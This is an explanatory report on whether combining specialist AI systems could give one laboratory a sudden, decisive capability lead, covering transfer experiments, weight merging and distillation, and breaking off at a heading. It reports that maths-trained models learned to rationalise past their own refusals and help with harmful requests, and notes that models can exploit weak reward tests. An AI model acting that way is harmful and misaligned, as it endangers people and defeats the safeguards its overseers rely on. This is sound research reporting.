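# Could combining AI systems from different fields give one organisation a sudden capability lead?

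## What is the claim, and what would count as a sudden lead?

The largest AI laboratories work on several fields at once. A single company may have separate teams building systems that prove theorems, write software and predict the shapes of proteins. Some forecasters think a company that combined such systems could suddenly move far ahead of every competitor. Others expect the combined system to continue a pattern of steady progress, with competitors still a few months behind. The disagreement matters well beyond the industry because a large enough lead in AI might bring economic or military power that nobody else could check.

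Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a company of this kind. Its AlphaProof proves mathematical statements, and its AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its coding agent, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), searches for better algorithms by using a language model to propose programs and automatic evaluators to score them. The company also has Gemini, a general-purpose model. In *From games to biology and beyond*, the laboratory's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) called the science models "highly specialized" and argued that breakthroughs in energy or medicine need general systems able to find connections between subjects. Gemini might, for example, use AlphaFold when it needed a protein's structure. Hassabis thinks such combinations will be critical for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the cognitive tasks people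 routinely do. In an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he also predicted that the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years will come from combining distant fields. His claims are about what combination can achieve, and they leave open whether it would put one company far ahead.

### Models, agents and training

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge from a huge number of examples, from post-training, which refines it for particular uses. An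 agent is a model inside software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps, for instance by editing files and running programs.

Much post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Where answers are checkable, a program can give the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the examples of exactly matching a known answer and passing a unit test, a small program that checks whether code does its job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable fields, and warns that a model may learn to exploit a weak test without solving the problem. Biology fits the method less well, because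 the check is often a laboratory experiment. A company with systems in all these fields should therefore expect some to improve much faster than others.

A specialist is an AI system trained or built mainly for one field, as AlphaFold is for proteins. A generalist is a single model meant to work across many fields, as Gemini is. The distinction is not always clear. AlphaEvolve does one kind of work but uses Gemini to do it. Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis presents it as a mode of the general Gemini model, while Bengio and colleagues count it among systems specialised for mathematics.

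### The claim in four steps

The argument for a sudden lead needs all of the following:

1. An organisation can combine its systems without losing the skills that made each of them useful.
2. The combined system performs far above the past trend.
3. It also performs far above any rival's best system.
4. The lead lasts long enough for the organisation to do something important with it.

Each step can fail even if all the steps above it on the list hold. A company might fold its protein model into its general model and find that the result is worse at proteins. The merger might work but only keep the company on the existing trend line, since earlier points on that line may also have come from companies combining systems. Two companies might have the same idea at about the same time and make the same jump. Or one company might jump ahead alone, only for rivals to reproduce its method within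 three months. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would have a 24% chance of holding. The 70% is invented, but it illustrates how easy it is to overestimate the whole argument when each step seems plausible.

"Combine" also covers several different procedures:

- Shared training teaches one model several fields together, in the hope of cross-domain transfer, meaning improvement in one field caused by training in another.
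- Consolidation turns several specialists into one generalist that keeps their skills, often by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.
- Orchestration divides a task among several systems and joins their results, leaving the systems themselves unchanged.
- Mutual improvement uses one system to make another better, as when a coding agent speeds up the training of a mathematics model.

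*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates orchestration with the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent assigns the work. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. The coordinating agent then writes the summary. Together the agents can do financial analysis, although none of them can do it alone. Orchestration is the kind of combination that a competitor could most easily imitate, provided it can rent or build agents of similar quality.

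### Measuring a jump

"Sudden" needs a definition, and the most careful one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has studied abrupt progress in the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have needed. The exact rule, from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, also subtracts the time that really passed:

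discontinuity = (new score − last score) ÷ old yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose company A holds the record on some test with a score of 100, and the record has been rising by 10 points a year. Half a year later, the trend predicts a record of 105, but company A combines its specialist AI systems and scores 135. The extra 30 points would have taken three years at the old rate, so the new system is three years ahead of trend.

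A jump of three years' progress is too small to report by AI Impacts' standards. The group records only jumps of more than ten years and calls them "large" only above a hundred. In its example, a record that stood at 600 and had been rising by two units a year reached 800 five years later, a discontinuity of 95 years. Those thresholds suit technologies such as ships and cotton gins, but three years is a very long time in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every seven months. At that pace, three years of progress makes the tasks about 35 times longer.

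A capability lead is how far one organisation's best system is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in performance or in months. When Company A stood at 100, its nearest rival, Company B, stood at 97. A's lead was therefore 3 points, or under four months at B's rate of 10 points a year. Half a year later, A has jumped to 135 and B has reached 102. A's lead is now 33 points, and B would need about 40 months to reach 135 at the same rate.

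In this example the jump and the lead grow together, but they don't have to. The jump, or discontinuity, is measured against past progress, while the lead is measured against a competitor. If B had reached 133 in the same half year, A's system would still be three years ahead of the old trend, but A's lead would be about ten weeks. A company could also stay three years ahead of everyone for a decade without producing a jump.

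The figure of 3.3 years also depends on B continuing to improve at its old rate. That is doubtful, because B can see from A's result that combination works. If B then improves by 40 points a year, it reaches 135 in ten months.

### Fast, sudden and decisive

Fast progress can be continuous. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, with no discontinuity if each new record falls on that trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Such a forecast doesn't require a jump, though the difference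 between a jump and such fast growth would matter little to most people living through it.

The speed of progress affects how much time a performance lead represents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, illustrates this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Likewise, a laboratory's performance lead can grow while its lead in time stays the same. If the whole field sped up from 10 points a year to 100, company A would still lead by 33 points, but that lead would shrink from 3.3 years to four months.

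A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which is a much higher bar than a record score. For states, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets the threshold at the ability to undermine a nuclear power's credible threat of retaliation. It adds that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other countries could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that no single step in capability is large enough to be decisive against a rival one step behind.

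Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress might produce a winner. His estimate of the lead required, as he restated it in the review, starts from a guess that a thirty-year technological lead was enough to dominate during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and Company A would qualify. But the scaling is a conjecture, as Kokotajlo admits, and the historical comparison is with powers that had armies and industries, which a company with a high test score does not have. He also came to think he had been wrong about how easily a leader could keep such a lead, because leads measured in time shrink as everyone speeds up.

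AI Impacts thinks a decisive advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity on the way. Its co-founder Katja Grace put it more loosely in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), writing that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seems less likely.

### The choice of yardstick

Whether a lead counts as sudden depends on what one measures, since a machine might improve suddenly on one metric and slowly on another. For the cotton gin alone, AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and injuries.

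Benchmark scores are the most common measure of AI capability, but most are percentages, which limits the improvement they can show. If a system scores 96%, its successor can gain at most four points, however much better it is, so the test will hide a jump that a harder test would show. The ranking of companies also changes from test to test. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that in October 2026 Google's new model led an evaluation of economically useful work in tax, law, coding and finance with 68.9%, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one software test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on another. Whether Google had a capability lead that month depends on which of these tests one considers important.

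The length of task that an agent can finish has no ceiling, but the size of a jump in it depends on which trend is fitted to the earlier data. Suppose the record goes from 10 minutes to 20 to 40 in successive years, and then to 160 the next year. If the trend is a yearly doubling, the expected record was 80 minutes, and the new system is one year ahead. If the trend is a straight line, the average gain is 15 minutes a year, so the extra 120 minutes are eight years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of seven years. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential trend in ambiguous cases, which seems right for AI and makes jumps look smaller.

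Economic value may be smoother than either. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first gun to do so is far better but far more expensive, and value for money hardly jumps. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, because explosive power per kilogram leapt in 1945 but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The theory also assumes that people see the threshold coming. If nobody expected a particular combination of AI systems to work, companies will not have bid up the cost of building it, and the first to try could get the gain cheaply.

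### Who expects what

The people who expect a sudden and lasting lead mostly fall under what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". They rely mainly on the idea that AI will speed up AI research, which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already debating in 2008. Gradualists expect continuous growth spread over many projects, with rivals always close behind. AI Impacts leans towards this view because large jumps are rare in the history of technology, though Grace concedes that many people who have thought about the question disagree with her. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability may first appear as a "patchwork" across many agents and firms. They think this could happen gradually, or quite suddenly if somebody introduces a much better orchestrator,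 in which case the jump might not belong to any single company.

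## Does training in one field make a model better in others?

In experiments, training a model in maths, science or coding often improves it in the other two, but several other skills barely improve without training of their own, and some kinds of training make a model worse at other things. Transfer between fields is the most direct way in which shared training could produce a surprising jump. If training a model on mathematics also made it a better programmer and a better biologist, a company working in many fields would get more out of each one than a company working in only one, whereas combining five independent fields would only give it five separate skills in one model.

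### Why skills carry over, and why they don't

A generalist model uses the same weights for every field. If training on physics problems gives it a good internal pattern (a "representation") for tracking changing quantities, it may use the same pattern to follow the variables in a program. Problem-solving habits might carry over too, such as checking an answer or abandoning an approach that isn't working ("backtracking").

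The best evidence that reasoning habits carry over between fields comes from a toy game. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 worked examples of Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The examples include many dead ends, second attempts and checks, but no science or programming. This training raised the score of Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school maths competition. Its score also rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming problems. Training on 20,000 real maths problems with just the final solutions raised its AIME score to only 17.0%. This suggests that the model gained more from seeing the process of searching for an answer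 than from seeing real mathematics.

But a model needs some knowledge to apply the habits to. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same Countdown training.

Sharing weights also has a drawback. Training for one field changes weights that another relies on, which is called interference, and the model may get worse at a skill it already had, which is called forgetting. Some skills also depend on facts, and a model that has never read about a drug's side effects can't discover them by checking its reasoning.

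Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account of how the same training can help one task and hurt another. In their simplified model, an AI system first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on training problems changes how often it picks each strategy, and the change spreads to other problems in proportion to how similar they look to the system. With a single training problem, the rule is:

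new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (new chance ÷ old chance on the training problem)^overlap

Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and trial and error half the time. Maths training raises its use of algebra on the training problem to 90%, leaving 10% for trial and error. The model then gets a scheduling puzzle that only trial and error can solve. If the overlap is 1, its chance of picking the right strategy falls from 50% to 10%. If the overlap is 0.5, the chance falls to 25%, and if it is 0, the chance stays at 50%. Training does the most harm when the new problem looks most like the old one but needs a different method.

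Real models seem to narrow their strategies in this way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that maths training cut the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

### Training one field at a time

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, in two sizes, on six different fields. Each copy trained on 3,000 problems from one field and was then tested on all six. Performance in maths, coding and science improved even when the training came from another field. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it) improved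 little unless the model trained on them directly.

Their explanation is that the original model had already been trained on a great deal of maths, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use that knowledge. This is plausible, and it makes the transfer less impressive. Other researchers had found that even random or wrong rewards raise the maths scores of some Qwen models. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also compared their smaller model before and after training on all six fields, giving both versions many attempts at each problem. On AIME, the earlier version caught up once each had 64 attempts, but on a logic puzzle that was probably rare in the model's earlier training, the later version stayed ahead. This suggests that much of the gain in maths came from using old skills more reliably, while the logic training added something new.

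Training in other fields also helped most on easy maths and coding problems, and did little or nothing for the hardest ones. This makes it less likely that transfer will carry a laboratory past the frontier, where the problems are hard.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 problems per field. The table gives the improvement in percentage points between the first and last steps of training.

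| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model scored 97.7% on the logic test after logic training, but between 26% and 33% after training on any other field. In maths, however, logic training worked almost as well as maths training.

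The science test, GPQA, offers four possible answers, so a model that guesses should get about 25%. The models started at 8% to 11%, and the one trained on maths gained nine points but still finished at only 19.6%. Starting scores so far below guessing suggest that the models often failed to give an answer in the form the marking program expected. Some of the "transfer" is probably just learning to use that form.

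*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested on other kinds of maths. On one test the original model scored only 13%, largely because it ignored the required answer format, so part of its later gain reflected better formatting rather than better maths. On a school-level test where the original model already formatted its answers correctly, reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, a real but modest gain.

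### Which fields help which

Models that have already learned to follow instructions avoid most of the formatting problem. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from two such models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained a specialist in each of five fields. Maths training raised the smaller model's GPQA score from 57.2% to 61.8%, almost matching the science specialist's 62.2%. Science training also improved maths performance. But on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, maths training added only 0.7 points to the smaller model's score and nothing to the larger one's, while coding training added 4.5 and 7.9 points.

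Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, found an even stronger link from maths to science. Maths training raised a model's score on GPQA, a science exam, from 42.7% to 58.5%, while science training raised it only to 53.8%. They suspect that GPQA scores depend more on calculation and logic than on scientific knowledge. If so, the result is weak evidence that maths training would help a model as much with scientific work, such as experiments in a biology laboratory.

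The two teams got different results from training on instruction following, which means obeying exact requests such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues found that it raised AIME 2024 scores from 56.0% to 67.8%, while Wu and colleagues found that it changed reasoning scores by two points at most. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues began with finished models that had already been through extensive training of this kind, so there may have been less ability left to bring out.

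A model needs specific training to use tools as an agent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on any one of the other four fields changed the score on a tool-use test by no more than 0.6 points, while agent training raised it from 50.1% to 59.1%. The other fields' training problems contain no tool calls, so they give the model no practice at making them. A model trained on all five fields together scored 60.7%. The extra 1.6 points are a small gain, but they suggest that reasoning can help an agent once it has learned to use its tools.

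The link between maths and science is the best supported, at least for exam questions. The link between maths and coding depends heavily on the model. Logic and tool use mostly need their own training, which matters for the claim about a sudden lead because long autonomous work is largely tool use.

### When one field damages another

The largest loss in Wu and colleagues' experiment came from training the smaller model to follow instructions, which cut its tool-use score from 63.9% to 54.1%. The loss grew as training went on. The larger model's score fell by less than a percentage point.

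The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science, then on maths, and its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they put maths first, the science score ended at 40.8%, slightly better than with science training alone. A laboratory could avoid much of this loss by mixing the fields. Training on three fields together gave scores of 80.4% in maths, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic. Training on the same data in sequence (science, then maths, then logic) gave 78.2% in maths, 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic.

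Training only on hard problems can also make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on all their maths problems with training on just the harder ones. Using only the harder problems raised the model's AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on an easy programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%. A company trying to set maths records might therefore make its model worse at programming and not notice if it tests only maths.

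Training in one field can also make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues found that after training on long worked solutions to maths problems, models complied more often with harmful requests. They would begin with a warning, justify helping as being "for educational purposes", and then help. This rationalising appeared in 67.3% of one model's responses, against 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles and now treated its own refusal as one, which would make this a harmful case of transfer.

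### Does the method of training matter more than the field?

For a while the answer seemed to be yes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning. The other learned by imitation, copying worked solutions from a stronger model. (Papers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.) Both became much better at maths, but elsewhere they went in different directions:

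| Test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words far less than imitation did, which may be why the model forgot less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a similar pattern but adds that gains outside maths were limited.

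Work in 2026 has weakened the contrast. Ren and colleagues repeated the imitation experiment and got the same poor transfer after one pass through the data. As they continued training, scores in other fields often dipped, then recovered and finally exceeded the original model's. After eight passes, the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 68.9%. Huan and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see such gains.

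Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the usual comparison is unfair in another way. A model trained by reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each problem, but a model trained by imitation normally sees one solution. When they gave the imitating model as many solutions as the reinforcement learning model had made attempts, about 138,000 in all, it transferred just as well.

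Hou and colleagues' main result supporting transfer is weaker than it looks. Reinforcement learning on maths raised the average score over twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, but three of the tests account for about eight of those ten points. On one of the three, a multiple-choice test with ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, again below the 10% expected from guessing. On two of the other nine tests, Hou and colleagues' scores show gains of 3.5 and 0.1 points.

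The choice of model may matter as much as the training method. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the same 48,000 maths problems to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning. On a planning test, Qwen's score rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of tool use, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Most of the other experiments described here used Qwen models, so their results may not hold for the private models of the leading laboratories. A company would have to experiment to find out which of its fields help each other, and a rival copying its training method might not get the same result.

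### Taking a field away

Another test is to remove a field from a model's training and measure how well the model still performs in it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this in October 2026 for safety reasons. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

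The unfiltered version was 57.5 points better than the previous model, and the filtered one was 48 points better. So the model kept about five-sixths of the improvement without the most relevant training material. This suggests that a model which gets better at programming and at long tasks also gets better at hacking, whether or not anyone trains it to hack. However, the filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

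The new Kimi model's hacking ability may have come from training in other fields, but this case can't prove it. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, cyber material had unintentionally entered the data and the training tasks. Filtering will probably miss some of that material. Ordinary programming data is also full of bug reports and security fixes, from which a model can learn a good deal about how software breaks.

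The 33% has another problem. The only controlled comparison is between the two versions of the new model, and it measures the 9.5 points that the removed material added. It doesn't explain the other 81 points, and the previous model may have differed in its data, its training and much else. That model, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American systems at exploiting software flaws, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports, so whatever general coding skill it had was not enough. A proper test would hold the security material fixed and vary the amount of general coding, but Moonshot had no commercial reason to run one.

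### The common factor in benchmark scores

People sometimes argue for transfer from a simpler observation, which is that models good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Factor analysis is a way of measuring this. It treats each score as the sum of a general part and a specific part:

score of a model on a test = the test's average + weight × the model's general level + a remainder

The general level is one number per model, and the weight is how strongly a given test depends on it. The method picks the levels and weights that account for as much of the variation in scores as possible. If the general level explains 90% of the variation, you can predict most of the differences between models' scores from that one number. If it explains only 20%, the fields are mostly separate.

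NIST, the US standards agency, published scores for seven models on eight tests of hacking, programming, knowledge and maths. With the tests on a common scale, a simple form of the method (principal component analysis) gives a first factor that explains about two-thirds of the variation. With only seven models, some of that would arise by chance. At least some of the remaining third reflects real differences in what the models are good at. The model with the best score on the software engineering test had the second-worst score on both maths tests. The seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on a broad test of knowledge, but between 16.7% and 73.5% on one of the hacking tests.

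A strong common factor would not show that training transfers between fields. A company that doubles its spending on both maths and coding will raise both scores, even if training in one does not affect the other. Comparing this company with a poorer one would then show a perfect correlation between maths and coding scores. Larger models, more data and better staff all produce the same pattern. Testing for transfer requires changing the training in one field while holding the others fixed, as the experiments above did.

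The common factor can also miss things that matter at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The two might rank differently on another employer's tasks. But a gap this large between models that tie on the index means a company could take a substantial lead in useful work that the usual measure doesn't show.

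### Generalists against dedicated systems

In mathematics, general-purpose models appear to have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, Deep Think solved five. It worked from the ordinary wording of the problems, whereas people had translated the 2024 problems into a formal language. How strongly this result supports general-purpose models depends on whether Deep Think counts as one, which is unsettled.

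Small open models give a cleaner comparison. Wu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-weight model on maths alone and another on all five of their fields. The mixed model scored 47.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 39.9% for the maths specialist, despite training on only about two-thirds as many maths problems. However, it trained for longer overall. On a strict test of instruction following, the specialist scored higher, with 42.8% to the mixed model's 37.9%.

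Even in maths, a model trained on several fields doesn't always beat a specialist. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model of 32 billion weights on their six fields and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths-focused model built from the same base. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, against 34.9% for the broad model. But it scored only 0.5% on the logic puzzles, where the broad model scored 45.2%.

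Dedicated models are harder to replace in some of the natural sciences. Predicting a protein's structure requires working out the positions of thousands of atoms, and AlphaFold learned to do this from structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory. Training a model on algebra doesn't provide those measurements. In Hassabis's example, Gemini calls on AlphaFold when it needs a structure, which suggests that Google DeepMind does not expect general reasoning to replace AlphaFold soon. A general model can still choose which protein to look at and what to do with the predicted structure.

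## Can separately trained specialists be turned into one model?

Separately trained specialists can usually be combined into one model, provided they all began as copies of the same model. In most direct comparisons, the best combined model scores within about two points of the specialists it replaces, and sometimes scores higher. There is much less evidence that a combined model can do things none of the specialists could do, which a sudden jump in capability would require.

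A company can add the specialists' weights together, train one model on all their problems from the start, or use the specialists as teachers for a new model.

### Weight merging

The cheapest route is arithmetic. A specialist begins as a copy of a base model, and training shifts its weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the specialist's gives a list of those shifts, which researchers call a task vector:

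task vector = specialist's weights − base model's weights

To merge several specialists, a company adds their task vectors back to the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector 1 + task vector 2 + … + task vector N)

Here λ is a scaling number that the company chooses, and it can differ for each specialist. For example, if a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.04 in the maths specialist and 0.98 in the coding specialist, the shifts are +0.04 and −0.02, which add up to +0.02. With λ = 0.6, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.012. It has moved less than a third as far as the maths specialist's weight did, and in the opposite direction from the coding specialist's.

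Conflicts like this across billions of weights could ruin both skills, but they often don't because the shifts mostly point in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their five specialists' task vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the layer they examined most closely, the highest similarity was 0.05, between maths and science. Adding two nearly perpendicular shifts leaves most of each intact.

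Performance depends heavily on λ. On their model with 8 billion weights, λ = 0.6 gave an average of 53.7% across eight tests, almost matching the 53.8% from using the right specialist for each test. Simply averaging the five specialists, equivalent to λ = 0.2, gave 43.9%, hardly better than the base model's 42.0%. But at λ = 1, the answers were more than three times as long as at λ = 0.3, and in about two-thirds of them the model reasoned at length although it was set not to.

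One of the more elaborate methods, TIES, keeps only the largest shifts, picks the more common direction for each weight, and averages the shifts that agree with it. It did worse than plain addition in Wu and colleagues' experiments and slightly better in *To Mix or To Merge*, so a company would have to try several methods.

### Mixed training

Mixed training needs no specialists at all. The company does one reinforcement learning run on problems from every field, with the appropriate checker for each, and maximises:

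share of field 1 × average reward in field 1 + … + share of field N × average reward in field N

The main decision is what share of the training problems each field gets. Wu and colleagues used 25% maths, 22% science, 22% coding, 19% instruction following and 12% agent work. The model improved quickly at maths because the science and coding problems helped too. They didn't help with instruction following, where progress depended almost entirely on how many instruction-following problems the model had seen.

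A company whose teams have already built specialists would be reusing their training problems and throwing away the models.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

The third route uses the specialists as teachers. It works like this:

1. The student, usually a copy of the base model, receives a problem from one field and writes its own answer.
2. The training software sends that answer to the specialist for the field.
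3. The specialist reads the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself.
4. The training algorithm makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the specialist rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write the ones it rated lower.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) favours this method because a student that only copies an expert's finished answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

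The quantity that training minimises is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. At each position in the answer, it is:

reverse KL = sum over all possible next tokens of [student's probability × log(student's probability ÷ specialist's probability)]

Training adds up this divergence over every token in the answer. Suppose the next token in an equation can only be a plus or a minus. The student gives plus a 90% chance and the specialist gives it 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if both models gave plus the same chance.

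"Reverse" means weighting by the student's probabilities rather than the specialist's. Training therefore penalises the student heavily for writing things the specialist would almost never write, but only lightly for omitting some of the specialist's good alternatives. The student may learn only one of the specialist's ways to solve a problem.

None of these steps checks whether the answer is right, so the student also learns to imitate the specialist's errors, and the formula doesn't reward it for doing better than the specialist. But the student learns quickly because it gets guidance on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for the whole answer.

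### Which route works best?

The two most direct comparisons used small Qwen3 models and the same five fields. The first two columns below come from Wu and colleagues. The last column comes from *To Mix or To Merge*, which used different tests and a different starting model. All figures are average percentages.

| | 4 billion weights, eight tests | 8 billion weights, eight tests | 4 billion weights, nine tests |
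|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the five fields | 57.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| The right specialist for each test | 63.9 | 53.8 | 60.2 |
| Weight merging | 63.7 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| Mixed training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 61.2 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 61.6 |

No route wins on average, but the routes differ widely on individual tests. On AIME 2025, Wu and colleagues' larger model scored 45.7% after mixed training, 41.4% after merging and 37.1% after distillation, while the maths specialist scored 39.2%. On the strict instruction-following test where mixed training fell about five points short of the specialist, merging did no better, but distillation matched the specialist. Distillation copies the specialists most faithfully. Mixed training does best where learning one field improves performance in another, but it can weaken performance in a field that gets no such help.

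Mixed training takes the least computing for a company starting from nothing. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed training used about 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), which was 58.3% of the amount needed to train five specialists and distil them. When both approaches had 1,000 training steps in total, mixed training averaged 61.2%, against 57.0% for training specialists and then merging them.

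If the specialists already exist, combining them can take much less compute than mixed training. For Wu and colleagues' smaller model, distillation took 741 GPU-hours and merging took a few minutes, while mixed training took 3,042 GPU-hours. A company with strong specialists can therefore test whether they combine well with fairly little compute.

Mixed training also made the model worse at judging its own reasoning, which the usual tests don't measure. *To Mix or To Merge* reports an experiment in which models read their own reasoning, without the final answer, and judged whether it was good enough to support a correct one. The model scored 83.3% on average before reinforcement learning. The merged and distilled models stayed above 80%, but the mixed one fell to 58.1%. The experiment used only one wording of the question, but a drop of 25 points is worrying if a model has to work alone for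 hours and notice its own mistakes.

### Distillation without training

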